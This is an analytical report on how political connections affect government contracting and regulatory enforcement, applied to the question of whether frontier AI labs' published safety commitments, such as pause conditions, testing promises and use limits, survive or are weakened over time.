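# Political connections and which safety commitments survive among frontier AI labs

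## What is a political connection, and when has a safety commitment survived?

A political connection is a tie between a firm and people in power. Firms form these ties by donating to campaigns, paying lobbyists, and hiring former officials or giving them board seats. Sometimes a firm is connected because its owner knows a president. Economists have spent decades measuring what these ties are worth, mainly by checking whether connected firms win more government contracts and whether public authorities treat them more leniently.

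Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have political ties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk) all have business with the US government, which they approach in very different ways. They have also made public promises about safety, such as holding back a model until certain safeguards are ready. Some of those promises are expensive to keep. The government may punish a lab for breaking a promise, but it may also be a customer that wants the promise dropped.

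A lab's political strategy consists of whom it funds, what access it seeks, and which laws it supports or opposes. Does that strategy affect which of its safety promises last? In particular, do good connections help a lab keep a burdensome promise, or do they make it easier to drop one?

### Measuring a connection

The most convenient measure in the United States is giving by corporate political action committees, or PACs. Federal law has barred companies from giving directly to candidates since 1907, so employees and shareholders pay into a separate fund, which may give each candidate no more than $5,000 a year. Researchers use PAC contributions largely because disclosure records go back to the 1970s. But Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) point out in their review of the field, *The Political Power of Firms*, that the sums are tiny compared with the policies at stake.

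Executives also donate in their own names. Teso (2025), whose work Bombardini and Trebbi discuss, found that directors and executives supply 19% of all federal campaign donations, and that their gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11% when the member joins a committee that matters to their firm. So some of this money follows the firm's interests and some reflects private conviction, but nobody has a reliable way to tell the two apart.

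Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010, firms and their owners have also been able to fund super PACs, committees that may spend any amount for or against candidates but may not give to them. Musk spent about $288 million on the 2024 election, roughly 0.25% of the combined revenue of Tesla and SpaceX by Bombardini and Trebbi's estimate. A researcher who looked only at those companies' PACs would miss this spending.

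Lobbying is a bigger and steadier expense, totaling more than $4 billion nationwide in 2023. Lobbyists must report their clients and fees, but they do not have to say which official they spoke to or what they asked for. People who spend less than 20% of their time lobbying do not have to register. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic senator, joined a lobbying firm as a "special policy adviser" in 2005 and registered as a lobbyist in 2016.

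"Dark money" is political money routed through nonprofit groups that never have to name their donors. Such a group may devote only half its spending to politics, but it can grant the other half to a second group, which spends half of that on politics and passes on the rest. If this continues, the political shares of each dollar (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) add up to the whole dollar. Bombardini and Trebbi leave dark money out of their totals because they cannot trace it, and say their totals are therefore too low.

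Personal ties require different evidence, usually career histories. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2015) counted a defense contractor as connected if one of its directors had worked in the armed forces, or had sat on another board with someone who had. Fewer than 1% of the contractors in the sample qualified. The measure is crude because it ignores how long ago a director served and leaves out friendships with officials. Other researchers count moves from a federal agency into a firm's top jobs within two years, or sort directors by party. The value of a party tie can change suddenly when the other party wins an election.

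A firm that could plausibly fund a politician's challenger may get its way without spending anything, because the politician gives in first. This kind of influence leaves no record, so low spending can mean either that a firm has no influence or that it has so much that it doesn't need to spend.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

A finding that firms with lobbyists hold far more government contracts than firms without them would be almost useless as evidence about the effect of lobbying. A large manufacturer has more money for lobbyists, but it also has more to sell to the government, so it would win more contracts even without them. Bombardini and Trebbi added up the measurable forms of influence for 716 large American companies and found that the total rises steeply with revenue.

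Firms in trouble also tend to lobby more, which distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Adelino and Dinc (2014), in *Corporate distress and lobbying*, found that firms in weaker financial health lobbied more when the 2009 stimulus package was on offer. Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, found that companies committing fraud spent 29% more on lobbying during the fraud than at other times. If firms hire lobbyists because an investigation is coming, the two will appear together in the data, and a careless reader will conclude that lobbying does not work or even backfires. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI lab whose lobbying spending jumps during a dispute with the government.

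Shared opinions can also explain why donors win contracts. Executives may donate to the ruling party because they agree with it, and their firm may win contracts because it makes what that party wants to buy. The donation and the contract then have a common cause, and neither caused the other. Firms that fear a customer boycott also choose less traceable ways to spend, so a group of supposedly unconnected firms will include some connected ones, and the measured gap between connected and unconnected firms will tend to be too small.

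### Designs that get around the problem

Economists look for situations in which something other than the firm's own choices alters its connections, or suddenly alters what those connections can deliver.

A close-election design relies on races decided by a few votes, where the outcome is nearly random. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) scores each firm by the number of narrow winners it donated to minus the number of narrow losers. A firm that backed three narrow winners and two narrow losers scores plus one. Because every firm with a score is a donor, a general eagerness to donate cannot explain the differences between them. Few firms hedged by donating to both sides, as only 9.9% of contributions went to more than one candidate in the same close race. However, the design measures the value of having given a modest sum to one more member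 of Congress, which may be a poor guide to the value of direct access to the White House.

A change of the party in power works on the same principle but is a bigger shock. In the 1994 election, both the House and the Senate changed hands. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compares procurement contracts before and after that election for companies whose directors had ties to the winning party and companies tied to the losing party. This design is the closest to the labs' situation, but it is less reliable than one based on a close election because a new majority may want to buy different things. Goldman and colleagues adjust for industry, which partly addresses that problem.

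Spending surges change the amount of money available while firms' connections stay fixed. After the attacks of September 2001, defense spending rose for reasons unrelated to contractors' lobbying. Ağca and Igan compared contracts from the fiscal year before the attacks with contracts from fiscal year 2003, the first for which agencies drew up budget requests after the attacks. They made the same comparison at civilian agencies, leaving out Homeland Security and the State Department, whose budgets the war also affected. If connected firms gain more than others only where the new money went, a general advantage of connected firms is a less likely explanation. However, Ağca and Igan's lobbying figures for the later period cover all of 2001, including the months after the attacks, when firms already knew that money was coming. Brogaard and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing the $831 billion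 stimulus of 2009 with close races in 2008, when donors could not have foreseen the stimulus.

A ban on donations removes one form of political connection. Lithuania outlawed corporate donations from January 2012. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2017) uses data on some 250,000 public contracts and more than 8,000 bidding firms from 2008 to 2013 to test whether former donors' chances of winning fell relative to those of firms that had never donated. The two groups' chances had moved in parallel for 40 months before the ban, so the non-donors are a reasonable guide to how donors would have fared without it. Baltrunaite found no sign that donors switched to bribes, which would in any case have preserved their advantage and made the ban look less effective than it was.

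None of these designs will work directly on the labs. Brogaard and colleagues compared 931 firms, but there are only five leading American labs. Their political connections were not randomly assigned, and their strategies differ along with their products, founders and finances. The older research can show what connections usually do for a firm, but the only evidence on the labs themselves is records of what happened and when, which are subject to the same selection problems.

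### What the labs have promised

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise to do or refrain from something to reduce harm from its models. Labs make many of these promises in safety frameworks, which are policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a lab will have in place once a model reaches them. A typical example is a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities.

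A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had both, while xAI had only conditions for halting release. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found that most leave the decision to pause to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider". A pause benefits the public, which would otherwise bear the harm. It also gives rival labs time to catch up, so the lab's own investors and managers have the strongest reason to want the promise dropped. Officials who fear losing a technological race to China may agree with them.

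Testing and disclosure promises require a lab to examine its models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check, and publish or share the results. These promises benefit regulators, customers and outside researchers, but they make work harder for the people trying to ship a model on time and for company lawyers, who know that a published warning can come up later in a lawsuit. Labs are more willing to promise tests than to give up control over the findings. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

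Use limits restrict what customers may do with a model, and they usually appear in usage policies and contracts. A lab might forbid using its model for mass surveillance or in weapons that fire without human approval. The safeguards in the frameworks deal mainly with unauthorized use, whereas a use limit can restrict lawful use by a paying customer. The customer is the one who wants the limit removed. The people it protects, those on whom the customer would otherwise use the model, are rarely party to the contract.

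When that customer is the government, politics affects the promise differently. To keep a use limit, a lab may need the authorities to tolerate a refusal, whereas a lab that skips a promised test needs them to overlook the omission.

### How a promise fails, and how to tell

A safety commitment fails most visibly when the company rewrites it. Stelling and colleagues document that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework between February and August 2025. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral pause commitments. Anthropic explained its change at length and xAI did not, which matters for judging the companies, but neither company's earlier promise is still in force.

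A lab can also reinterpret a promise without changing its text. This is easier when the promise uses words like "severe" and "acceptable" or depends on comparisons with competitors. In the Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, the critical threshold applied only to a model that "would uniquely enable" an attack. Once a rival releases an equally capable model, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, and the promise stops binding.

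A lab may also ignore what it wrote. Reading its framework cannot reveal this, a limit Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their own scores. The evidence has to come from employees, regulators, outside testers or an admission by the lab.

Finally, a legal document that promises less may replace a voluntary promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but it leaves much of the content to the developer. A cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise only what it is certain to do. The new promise can be enforced in court but may cover less than the old one. This may or may not be a loss overall, but if the content shrank, the original promise did not survive.

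A commitment has survived if it is still in force in at least its original strength and the lab has followed it when doing so was costly. To apply this to a particular promise:

1. Write down the promise as the lab first published it, with the date, the condition that triggers it and the person who decides.
2. Set the current text beside it, including any legal filing that has replaced it. If the lab may now do something that the old wording ruled out, the promise has failed, however good the reasons.
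3. Find an occasion when keeping the promise would have cost the lab something it wanted, such as a release date or a contract.
4. Establish what the lab did, preferably from someone other than the lab.

If no such occasion has arisen, the promise is untested, and saying it has survived would overstate the evidence. One example is a pause commitment that no model has ever triggered.

The test favors labs that promised little, because they have fewer promises to break. Before its rewrite, Anthropic's framework scored 49% on governance, the highest of the twelve, while Google DeepMind's scored 12%. Simply counting broken promises would therefore make the vaguer company look better. It is fairer to compare labs on the same promise and record which labs never made it.

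## Do politically connected firms win more government contracts?

Politically connected firms usually do win more government contracts. Studies with quite different research designs have found this advantage in the United States, Brazil, several Eastern European countries and a sample of 27 countries. Its size is harder to determine, partly because researchers report it in units that look alike but mean different things.

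### Percent and percentage points

Brazilian mayors set their town's budget and appoint the officials who write the tender documents, so they have a lot of say over who gets a contract. In *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections*, Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026) compared firms that had donated to narrow winners of the 2008 and 2012 mayoral races with firms that had donated to narrow losers. They checked whether each firm won any contract from that town in the next three years.

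Donors to narrow losers had about a 41% chance of winning a government contract, compared with about 56% for donors to narrow winners. The difference is 15 percentage points, which is a 37% increase. Misreading the 37% as percentage points would put the winners' donors at 78%, and misreading the 15 points as a 15% increase would put them at 47%.

Multiplying a percentage effect by the starting chance of winning gives the change in that chance. For example, 0.37 × 41% is about 15 percentage points. The conversion is impossible if a study does not give the starting chance. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto also looked at two less familiar ties, which show how much a percentage effect can differ from the change in percentage points. Some firms had sold things like flyers or fuel to a candidate's campaign, and others had an owner who belonged to a party in the candidate's coalition.

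| Firm's tie to the candidate | Chance of a contract if the candidate narrowly lost | Chance if the candidate narrowly won | Gain in points | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the campaign | 41% | 56% | 15 | 37% |
| Sold goods or services to the campaign | 31% | 43% | 12 | 38% |
| Owner belonged to a coalition party | about 10% | about 12% | 2 | 20% |

The 20% relative gain for party members is only 2 percentage points, because few of these firms sell anything to the town.

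The estimate for donors is less reliable than it looks. It includes races with margins of up to about 20 points, a wide limit for a close race. Halving that limit leaves the estimate almost unchanged at 14 points but makes it so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The estimate for campaign suppliers is based on far more firms and holds up under every variation. Because the records do not list the firms that bid and lost, neither estimate can show whether connected firms win more of their bids or bid more often.

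### The American evidence

In the 1994 election, Republicans took both houses of Congress from the Democrats. Goldman and colleagues found that procurement contracts then rose sharply for companies whose directors had ties to the winning party and fell sharply for companies with ties to the losing party. In an earlier version of the study, *Political Connections and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, Rocholl, Goldman and So also used the 2000 election and found the same pattern.

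But both elections moved power toward the Republicans, so a change in what the government wanted to buy could still explain part of the result. An election that moved power the other way would be a stronger test.

The differences between connected and unconnected firms were larger during the defense surge after September 2001, but the evidence that connections caused them is weaker. Defense contracts grew by 25%, from $170 billion in fiscal 2002 to $212 billion in fiscal 2003. Ağca and Igan find that contracts grew by 47% for defense firms that lobbied and 11% for those that did not. They grew by 40% for campaign donors, compared with 12% for other defense firms, and by 55% for firms with board ties to the Pentagon, compared with 14% for those without. For a firm with the median $1.9 million in contracts before the surge, lobbying was associated with about $660,000 in additional revenue.

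The growth rates of 47% and 11% differ by 36 percentage points. If two firms had started at the same level, the one that lobbied would have ended up with about 32% more than the other, which is the "around one third" in the study's abstract.

Ağca and Igan state that their data do not identify a causal link. They checked whether lobbying firms were the ones best able to expand production in a war, but found that the additional contracts went mainly to firms that were smaller or performed worse. The link between lobbying and contracts was also stronger where contracts received less scrutiny. These findings make merit a poor explanation, but experienced lobbyists may also know how to write a winning bid.

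Estimates based on close elections offer better grounds for a causal claim, and they show smaller effects. In their 2016 draft, which covers 82,771 contracts signed between 2001 and 2010, Brogaard and colleagues found that backing one more narrow winner made a firm 2.0% more likely to receive a contract. The figure was 3.8% for contracts under the 2009 stimulus. Backing a member of a committee that handles spending had 2.9 to 7.0 times the average effect. Firms gained about as much from backing winners whose state or district they did not operate in, so members of Congress were not just favoring local employers.

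Brogaard and colleagues also report that connected firms' contracts were $11.7 million larger at signing. That number is hard to interpret because the average contract in the sample was worth only $4.0 million at signing. It probably refers to the combined value of a firm's contracts.

Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2023), in *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, objected that close congressional races are too rare to tell us much about contracting as a whole. They used about 440,000 federal contracts from 2004 to 2015 and compared those from the same purchasing office, state, industry and congressional term. This approach gave up the near-randomness of close races. They confirmed that donors win more contract revenue, but focused mainly on how donors win it, using an index of warning signs such as an unpublished call for bids or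 a single bid.

An increase in a firm's donations from $10,000 to $5 million raised the index by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect for such a large change in giving. A high score does not prove favoritism, since an agency may receive a single bid because only one company makes the product. Donations were also not randomly assigned, but the comparison within a single purchasing office removes many of the differences that bias a raw comparison of donors with non-donors.

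### Hiring former officials and banning donations

Firms can also form connections by hiring former government employees, and these connections are perhaps more valuable. *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024) examined procurement in 27 countries between 2009 and 2017. Firms with a former employee of the purchasing government among their managers or directors won contracts worth 31.3% more and were 6.0% more likely to receive a contract. In defense, having former military staff from the purchasing country raised contract values by about 40%, with increases of 88% for high-ranking officers and 26% for lower ranks.

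A retired general could help a firm win contracts through contacts at the ministry or through knowledge of what the army needs and how it buys. The larger effect of high rank fits both explanations. To get closer to cause and effect, Cumming and colleagues looked at what happened when connected people died or retired. This addresses the concern that successful contractors are better able to hire generals, but it cannot separate influence from expertise, because a firm that loses its general loses both.

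The 40% average across countries is also a poor guide to any particular country, including the United States. Cumming and colleagues estimate that the effect of a connection on contract value falls from 63.4% to 9.2% when government effectiveness rises by one standard deviation.

Firms win fewer contracts after losing a political connection. Baltrunaite found that after Lithuania banned corporate donations, former donors' probability of winning a tender fell by 5 percentage points relative to firms that had never donated. This is among the most convincing results in the field, since the ban applied to every donor at once. However, it measures only the effect of donations, because the ban left personal ties between company owners and ministers in place.

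### Discretion and political appointees

Connected firms seem to do best where officials have room to choose. *Procuring low growth* (Fazekas, Poltoratskaya and colleagues, 2024) showed this for Bulgaria with data on about 500,000 firms a year and nearly 150,000 contracts. It counted a firm as connected if an officeholder or an officeholder's relative managed or partly owned it. About 7% of connected firms won at least one contract, compared with 4% of all firms. But connected firms had 77% more employees than other firms in their industry, so some of that gap reflects size.

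Fazekas and colleagues report that connected firms were 18 to 32 percent more likely to win contracts, depending on the type of connection, after adjusting for industry, size, age and state ownership. These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect because they appear to be probit coefficients, which measure a shift along a bell curve rather than a change in probability. For a firm with a 4 percent chance of winning, a coefficient of 0.20 would raise the chance to about 6 percent, an increase of roughly half.

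The direction of the effect and the pattern behind it are more certain. Among firms that won contracts, connected ones were more likely to have won through tenders with several warning signs, such as a very short deadline for bids. They were no more likely than other firms to win competitive tenders. If they had been winning because of better management, they should have done well in those too.

In Hungary, a reform let public buyers use a more discretionary procedure for contracts below a certain value. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) found an unusual number of contracts just under the limit, which indicates that buyers were adjusting the values to avoid holding an auction. Discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors, and helped connected firms.

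In the United States, a federal contract above $12.5 million that skips open competition needs approval from a high-ranking official, usually a political appointee. In data on American donors, Fazekas and colleagues found that donors' contracts clustered just above this threshold, while other firms' contracts did not. This is surprising because a firm hoping for a quiet favor would be expected to stay below it. Non-donors' contracts showed fewer warning signs above the threshold than below it, as they should if the additional review works, but donors' contracts showed no such improvement.

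Contracts without competition also need further approval above $650,000, but typically from someone who is not a political appointee. Warning signs became less common above that line for donors and non-donors alike, which suggests that the problem lies with the appointees rather than with reviews in general. Fazekas and colleagues do not call this a causal estimate, because if someone deliberately pushed donors' contracts over the $12.5 million line, those contracts are not comparable with the ones just below it. The wider pattern is still consistent with their finding, since donations had about 2.5 times as much effect in the executive departments most exposed to political control as in independent commissions.

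After a former Hyundai executive became president of South Korea, people from his old company and university took over many state-owned firms. Private firms whose chief executives came from the same company or university then gained contracts worth about 3% of their assets a year. Schoenherr (2018), whose work Cumming and colleagues discuss, found that connected firms also carried out their contracts less well. Of the cases here, this is the closest to that of AI labs whose leaders have personal access to a president.

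### Contract terms and renegotiation

Political connections can continue to benefit a firm after it signs a contract. Agencies modified 72.8% of the American contracts that Brogaard and colleagues studied in 2016 after signing them, adding $8.1 million and almost nine months on average. Firms that had backed more candidates who narrowly won were 1.9% more likely to receive more money, 2.7% more likely to get an extended deadline, and 2.1% more likely to have contracts with weaker monitoring.

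The published version of this research, *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021), focuses on renegotiation and uses a different design. It examines what happened around the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians, which break a firm's connection at a time the firm did not choose. Deaths are the cleaner test, since a politician may resign over a scandal that involves the firm. The paper found that connected firms bid low at first and later negotiate better amounts, deadlines and incentives.

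Suppose one firm bids $10 million for a job and expects the agency to hold it to that price. A connected rival bids $9 million, expecting to get another $3 million later, and wins. An auditor who looked only at the bids would find nothing wrong, because the agency appears to have saved $1 million, but it will end up paying $2 million more than the first firm bid.

This complicates the reassuring result from Bulgaria. Competitive tenders may stop officials from picking a favorite, but they help less if the winner can change the terms afterward, and Fazekas and colleagues had no data on what happened to the Bulgarian contracts after the award. For the same reason, studies of initial contract values will tend to understate what a connection is worth.

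Donors may also get better terms from the start. In *It is a Sweetheart of a Deal*, Ferris, Houston and Javakhadze (2019) built an index of four generous contract terms and found that firms that made larger political contributions received better terms. They measured an association, and larger donors may be better negotiators for reasons unrelated to their contributions.

Baránek and Titl (2020), in *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that favoritism toward politically connected firms in the Czech Republic raised contract prices by 8% of the estimated cost, with no gain in quality. *Political connections and misallocation of procurement contracts* estimates overpricing in Ecuador at $475 million a year, based on what connected and unconnected firms charged for the same standardized goods and services. If the goods weren't the same, a higher price might reflect a better product.

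### Ties to the losing side

The 1994 election suggests that connections to the losing party can harm a company, not just fail to help it. Companies with directors from that party lost government business they already had.

Hungarian data for 1992 to 2012 show a similar pattern. A firm counts as connected if one of its representatives has run for office on a party's ballot. Over an electoral cycle, firms connected to the ruling coalition increased their share of all connected contract winners by about 15 percentage points, enough to turn an even split into 65 to 35. This is a share of winners, so it cannot be compared with Brazil's 15 points or Lithuania's 5, which are changes in an individual firm's chance of winning. Some of the shift came from changes in who bid, but among the firms that did bid, those connected to the government were still more likely to win.

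Favoritism looks milder in the data on American donors. Fazekas and colleagues found that large donations to the president's party raised the index of warning signs by 0.21 standard deviations, while large donations to the opposition had no clear effect. They conclude that the government rewards firms for backing the party in power but does not punish them for backing the other. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a benefit to all large donors, whichever party they support.

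The milder result may be consistent with the 1994 election because a company can donate to both parties more easily than it can find a director who has been both a Republican and a Democratic official. About half of American donor firms gave roughly equal amounts to both parties. A firm visibly attached to one party may therefore gain more when that party wins and lose more when it loses. The same would apply to an AI lab whose leaders are publicly identified with a party or a president.

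The close-election studies cannot separate the benefit of backing the winner from the penalty for backing the loser. In Brazil, 56% of the winners' donors and 41% of the losers' donors received contracts, but the comparison does not show how either group would have done without donating. The 15-point gap could come from new mayors favoring their own donors, excluding their opponents' donors, or any mixture of the two.

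### Why donors' share prices barely move

If connections bring in contracts, a firm's share price should rise when a candidate it donated to wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) tested this with nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, stock returns were essentially identical for firms whose candidate barely won and firms whose candidate barely lost. They also followed betting odds during Senate campaigns and found little sign that donors' share prices rose as their candidate's chances improved.

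This is strong evidence, because the result held for large and small firms, for Senate and governors' races, and both before and after *Citizens United*. It also casts doubt on claims that donations bring enormous returns. Eichholtz and Floroiu (2017), discussed by Cumming and colleagues, found that each dollar of donations is associated with $410 in additional procurement awards. If donations caused those awards, they would be one of the best investments available, yet Fowler and colleagues point out that many large firms do not even have a PAC. The more likely explanation is that firms with a lot of government business also donate.

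A null result in the stock market is compatible with a real effect on contracts. Fowler and colleagues can rule out gains above 0.3% of a firm's value for each additional connected politician, which is $30 million for a firm worth $10 billion. If one more narrow winner brought that firm the full $11.7 million in additional contracts that Brogaard and colleagues reported in 2016, and the firm kept a tenth of that as profit, it would gain about $1.2 million, far too little to show up in the share price. Even ten years of such gains would total well below $30 million.

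This works less well for small firms. For one worth $300 million, the same $1.2 million would be 0.4% of its value, yet Fowler and colleagues found no return among smaller firms either. (A test on part of the sample is less precise, so it might miss an effect of that size.)

Winning contracts through politics also has drawbacks that offset the gains. *Follow the Money* (Grotteria, 2023) finds that firms lobby to increase their share of government contracts, but that political competition makes their future less certain. Investors then demand a higher return, and the firm has less reason to invest in research. In their study of 27 countries, Cumming and colleagues found that contracts won through connections lowered firm value in developed countries.

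Comparing donors to narrow winners with donors to narrow losers also leaves out firms that gave nothing. As Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight (2017), nobody knows what would have happened to these corporations if they had not donated. If donating mainly helps a firm keep its access to whoever is in office, both groups of donors may benefit equally, and the comparison will show no difference.

Some findings conflict with the null result. Brogaard and colleagues reported in 2016 that the contracts firms gain by backing candidates who narrowly win raise their return on assets by 4.3% relative to the average. If investors value a firm at 20 times its yearly profit, a 4.3% increase in profit that lasts only two years should add about 0.43% to its share price, which exceeds Fowler and colleagues' limit. Either the gain in profit is smaller, or it applies to a narrow group of firms, or investors fail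 to notice it.

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) conflicts even more directly with the result from Fowler and colleagues. Akey used close special elections to Congress, where the market's reaction is easier to isolate because hundreds of other races are not decided at the same time. The gap in value between firms that had backed the winner and firms that had backed the loser was 1.7% to 6.8%, many times the limit of 0.3%. But special elections are rare, and a small sample can easily produce a large estimate by chance. Fowler and colleagues also looked for larger effects where one would expect them and found none. Their study is the better guide to ordinary PAC contributions to members of Congress, and the average donor's return is probably close to zero. Their test does not cover former officials on the board or a personal tie to a president, which the contract studies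 suggest are worth a good deal more than a check to a candidate.

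## Do politically connected firms face less enforcement?

Politically connected firms usually get more lenient treatment when they break rules, mostly late in a case, when officials decide whether to act and how much to demand. There is less evidence that connections prevent investigations, and in one kind of routine review connected firms get more scrutiny than other firms. This matters for AI labs because some safety commitments are now legally binding, and a lab that expects leniency has less reason to keep them.

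### The stages of a case

Most cases against companies go through four stages. Someone detects a possible violation, an agency investigates, officials decide whether to take formal action, and an official or a judge sets the penalty. Different people are in charge at each stage. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges, career staff can open an investigation on their own, but formal action requires a vote by the five commissioners, who are political appointees.

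Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigate and make a recommendation to the administrator, a political appointee, who can fine the firm or refer a severe case to the Justice Department. The EPA can even decide not to collect a penalty after a court has imposed it, according to *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021).

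Members of Congress don't decide these cases, but they set the agencies' budgets and question their leaders at hearings, and congressional staff regularly talk to senior officials. Some regulators also hope to work for a politician or a lobbying firm later. An official who wants to favor a connected firm can easily justify inaction, because no agency can pursue every violation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should usually defer to an agency's decision not to act.

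Penalty counts alone are weak evidence of leniency. Suppose 100 connected and 100 unconnected firms commit the same violation. The agency investigates 40 firms in each group, then fines 20 of the unconnected firms and only 10 of the connected ones. The agency would be lenient at the stage of formal action. But if only 50 connected firms had committed the violation, an agency that treated both groups the same would also have fined 10 of them. A convincing study has to measure what the firms did, whether the agency investigated them, and what they paid.

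### Detection

Yu and Yu studied large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Firms that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer than firms that did not, and regulators were 38% less likely to detect their frauds. In the 2008 draft of their study, they estimated that another 90 days without detection is worth $36.5 million to a firm that spends $2 million a year on lobbying and commits fraud for two years, because its share price falls later. Insiders at lobbying firms also sold about four times as much of their stock during the fraud as insiders at the other fraudulent firms.

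Lobbying could delay detection without any official treating the firm leniently. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, lobbied successfully to keep certain kinds of debt off its books and to block regulation of its derivatives trading. Lax rules like these make fraud harder for even an honest investigator to detect.

The 117 days may be too low an estimate of lobbying's effect, because the sample contains only frauds that were eventually uncovered and so leaves out any that lobbying helped firms hide for good. It may also be too high, because firms lobby more once a fraud is under way, and a fraud that lasts longer for some unrelated reason gives the firm more time to start lobbying. Yu and Yu adjust for firm size and industry, which makes the delay even longer but does not solve this second problem.

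### Formal action and penalties at the SEC

The SEC often considers a case when a company has to correct a serious error in its published accounts. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that firms with long-term connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face an SEC enforcement action and paid lower penalties if they did. Donations reduced the risk most when they went to politicians who were well placed to pressure the SEC.

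International Business Times reported that the study covers more than 7,300 restatements from 1996 to 2006, and that an additional $1 million in PAC contributions over five years halved a firm's chance of prosecution. That is a lot for a corporate PAC, equal to giving the maximum of $5,000 per year to 40 more candidates in each of the five years. Firms whose lobbyists had worked at the SEC saw larger reductions in both the risk of a case and the penalty.

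Correia suggests that politicians may not need to intervene to protect a connected firm. If the SEC already knows that a firm has political connections, it can expect more trouble from a case against that firm and may pursue another firm instead.

Comparing only firms that have restated their accounts partly controls for differences in conduct, since every firm has admitted an error. But a restatement can correct anything from a misread accounting rule to a deliberate fraud, and connected firms may have made more of the harmless errors. A Cato Institute brief on American banks also offers an innocent explanation for the effect of lobbying. A bank that lobbies may give its regulator better information, so the regulator sees less need for a costly formal action.

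Individual executives also seem to benefit. *Negation of Sanctions* (Fulmer, Knill and Yu, 2023) found that political contributions were associated with milder civil and criminal sanctions for executives who had committed fraud. A 2018 draft reported that donors paid smaller fines, received shorter bans from running public companies, and spent less time in prison or on probation. The benefit was larger for executives who gave to powerful politicians and for those in top positions at firms with weak boards.

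Executives who donate are probably richer than those who don't and can afford better lawyers, who would also get them lower fines. A good lawyer can drag out a case too, which might explain why Fulmer and colleagues found that the SEC took longer to resolve cases involving donors.

They also found that contributions helped shift penalties from the guilty manager to the company, so the shareholders, who were often the victims of the fraud, end up paying them. A study that counts only what companies pay would record the shift as harsher enforcement against a connected firm, even though the person responsible got off lightly.

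### Equal pollution, equal scrutiny, lower fines

The best evidence of leniency comes from enforcement of the Clean Air Act, which limits emissions from factories, power stations and other sources. Heitz and colleagues used House and Senate races from 1980 to 2010 that were decided by less than five points. For each company, they calculated the share of the candidates it had backed in these races who won, so a company that had backed three winners and one loser scored 0.75. They then looked at the company's dealings with the EPA and state regulators in the following year, comparing each company with itself at other times.

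Companies that had backed more winning candidates faced as many investigations as companies that had backed fewer, but they received fewer penalties and paid less in total. To test whether this was because they polluted less, Heitz and colleagues matched factories to government air monitors within two miles. The readings showed no clear difference for any of the seven pollutants, though the connected companies may have emitted slightly more carbon monoxide.

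This combination of findings is stronger evidence than a low penalty count alone because it addresses the main innocent explanations, which are that connected companies polluted less or that the EPA investigated them less often, for reasons unrelated to politics, and so lacked the evidence to fine them. Wealth, good lawyers and a general habit of donating can't easily explain the gap either, because near-random election results determined which companies had a connection in office. The remaining difference is in how officials treated similar companies after investigating them.

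Companies also lost this advantage when a politician they had backed lost office. Their penalties went up, although the number of investigations again stayed the same. Unusually good lawyers are therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, since a company would have kept them after the election.

The effect is fairly small for an average company. Raising the share of winners by one standard deviation, or 32 percentage points, lowers total fines by about 4.4%. This percentage is rough because most companies pay nothing in most years, so Heitz and colleagues measured fines on a logarithmic scale adjusted to include zeros. On that scale, going from no fine to $100,000 counts about 17 times as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The total can therefore fall because some companies avoid a fine, even if the fines that are paid are no smaller. Heitz and colleagues conclude that connected companies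 also receive smaller fines when the EPA acts, but their figures do not separate smaller fines from fewer fines.

The statistical support is better for some outcomes than for others. The result for total fines only just passes the usual test for ruling out chance, while the results for federal fines and for state fines pass it easily. (The notes below the tables list the significance stars in reverse order, so a reader who relies on them will mistake the weakest results for the strongest.)

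The air monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and neighboring factories, which could hide a small difference in emissions. They would not detect poor record-keeping, which can also violate the Clean Air Act.

Regulators were more lenient toward companies connected to members of the committees that oversee the EPA or decide its budget. They were also more lenient toward large donors, including companies that gave a winning candidate the legal maximum of $10,000 for the two-year election cycle (9% of cases). Both patterns fit the idea that companies gain influence through politicians who can make the agency's work harder.

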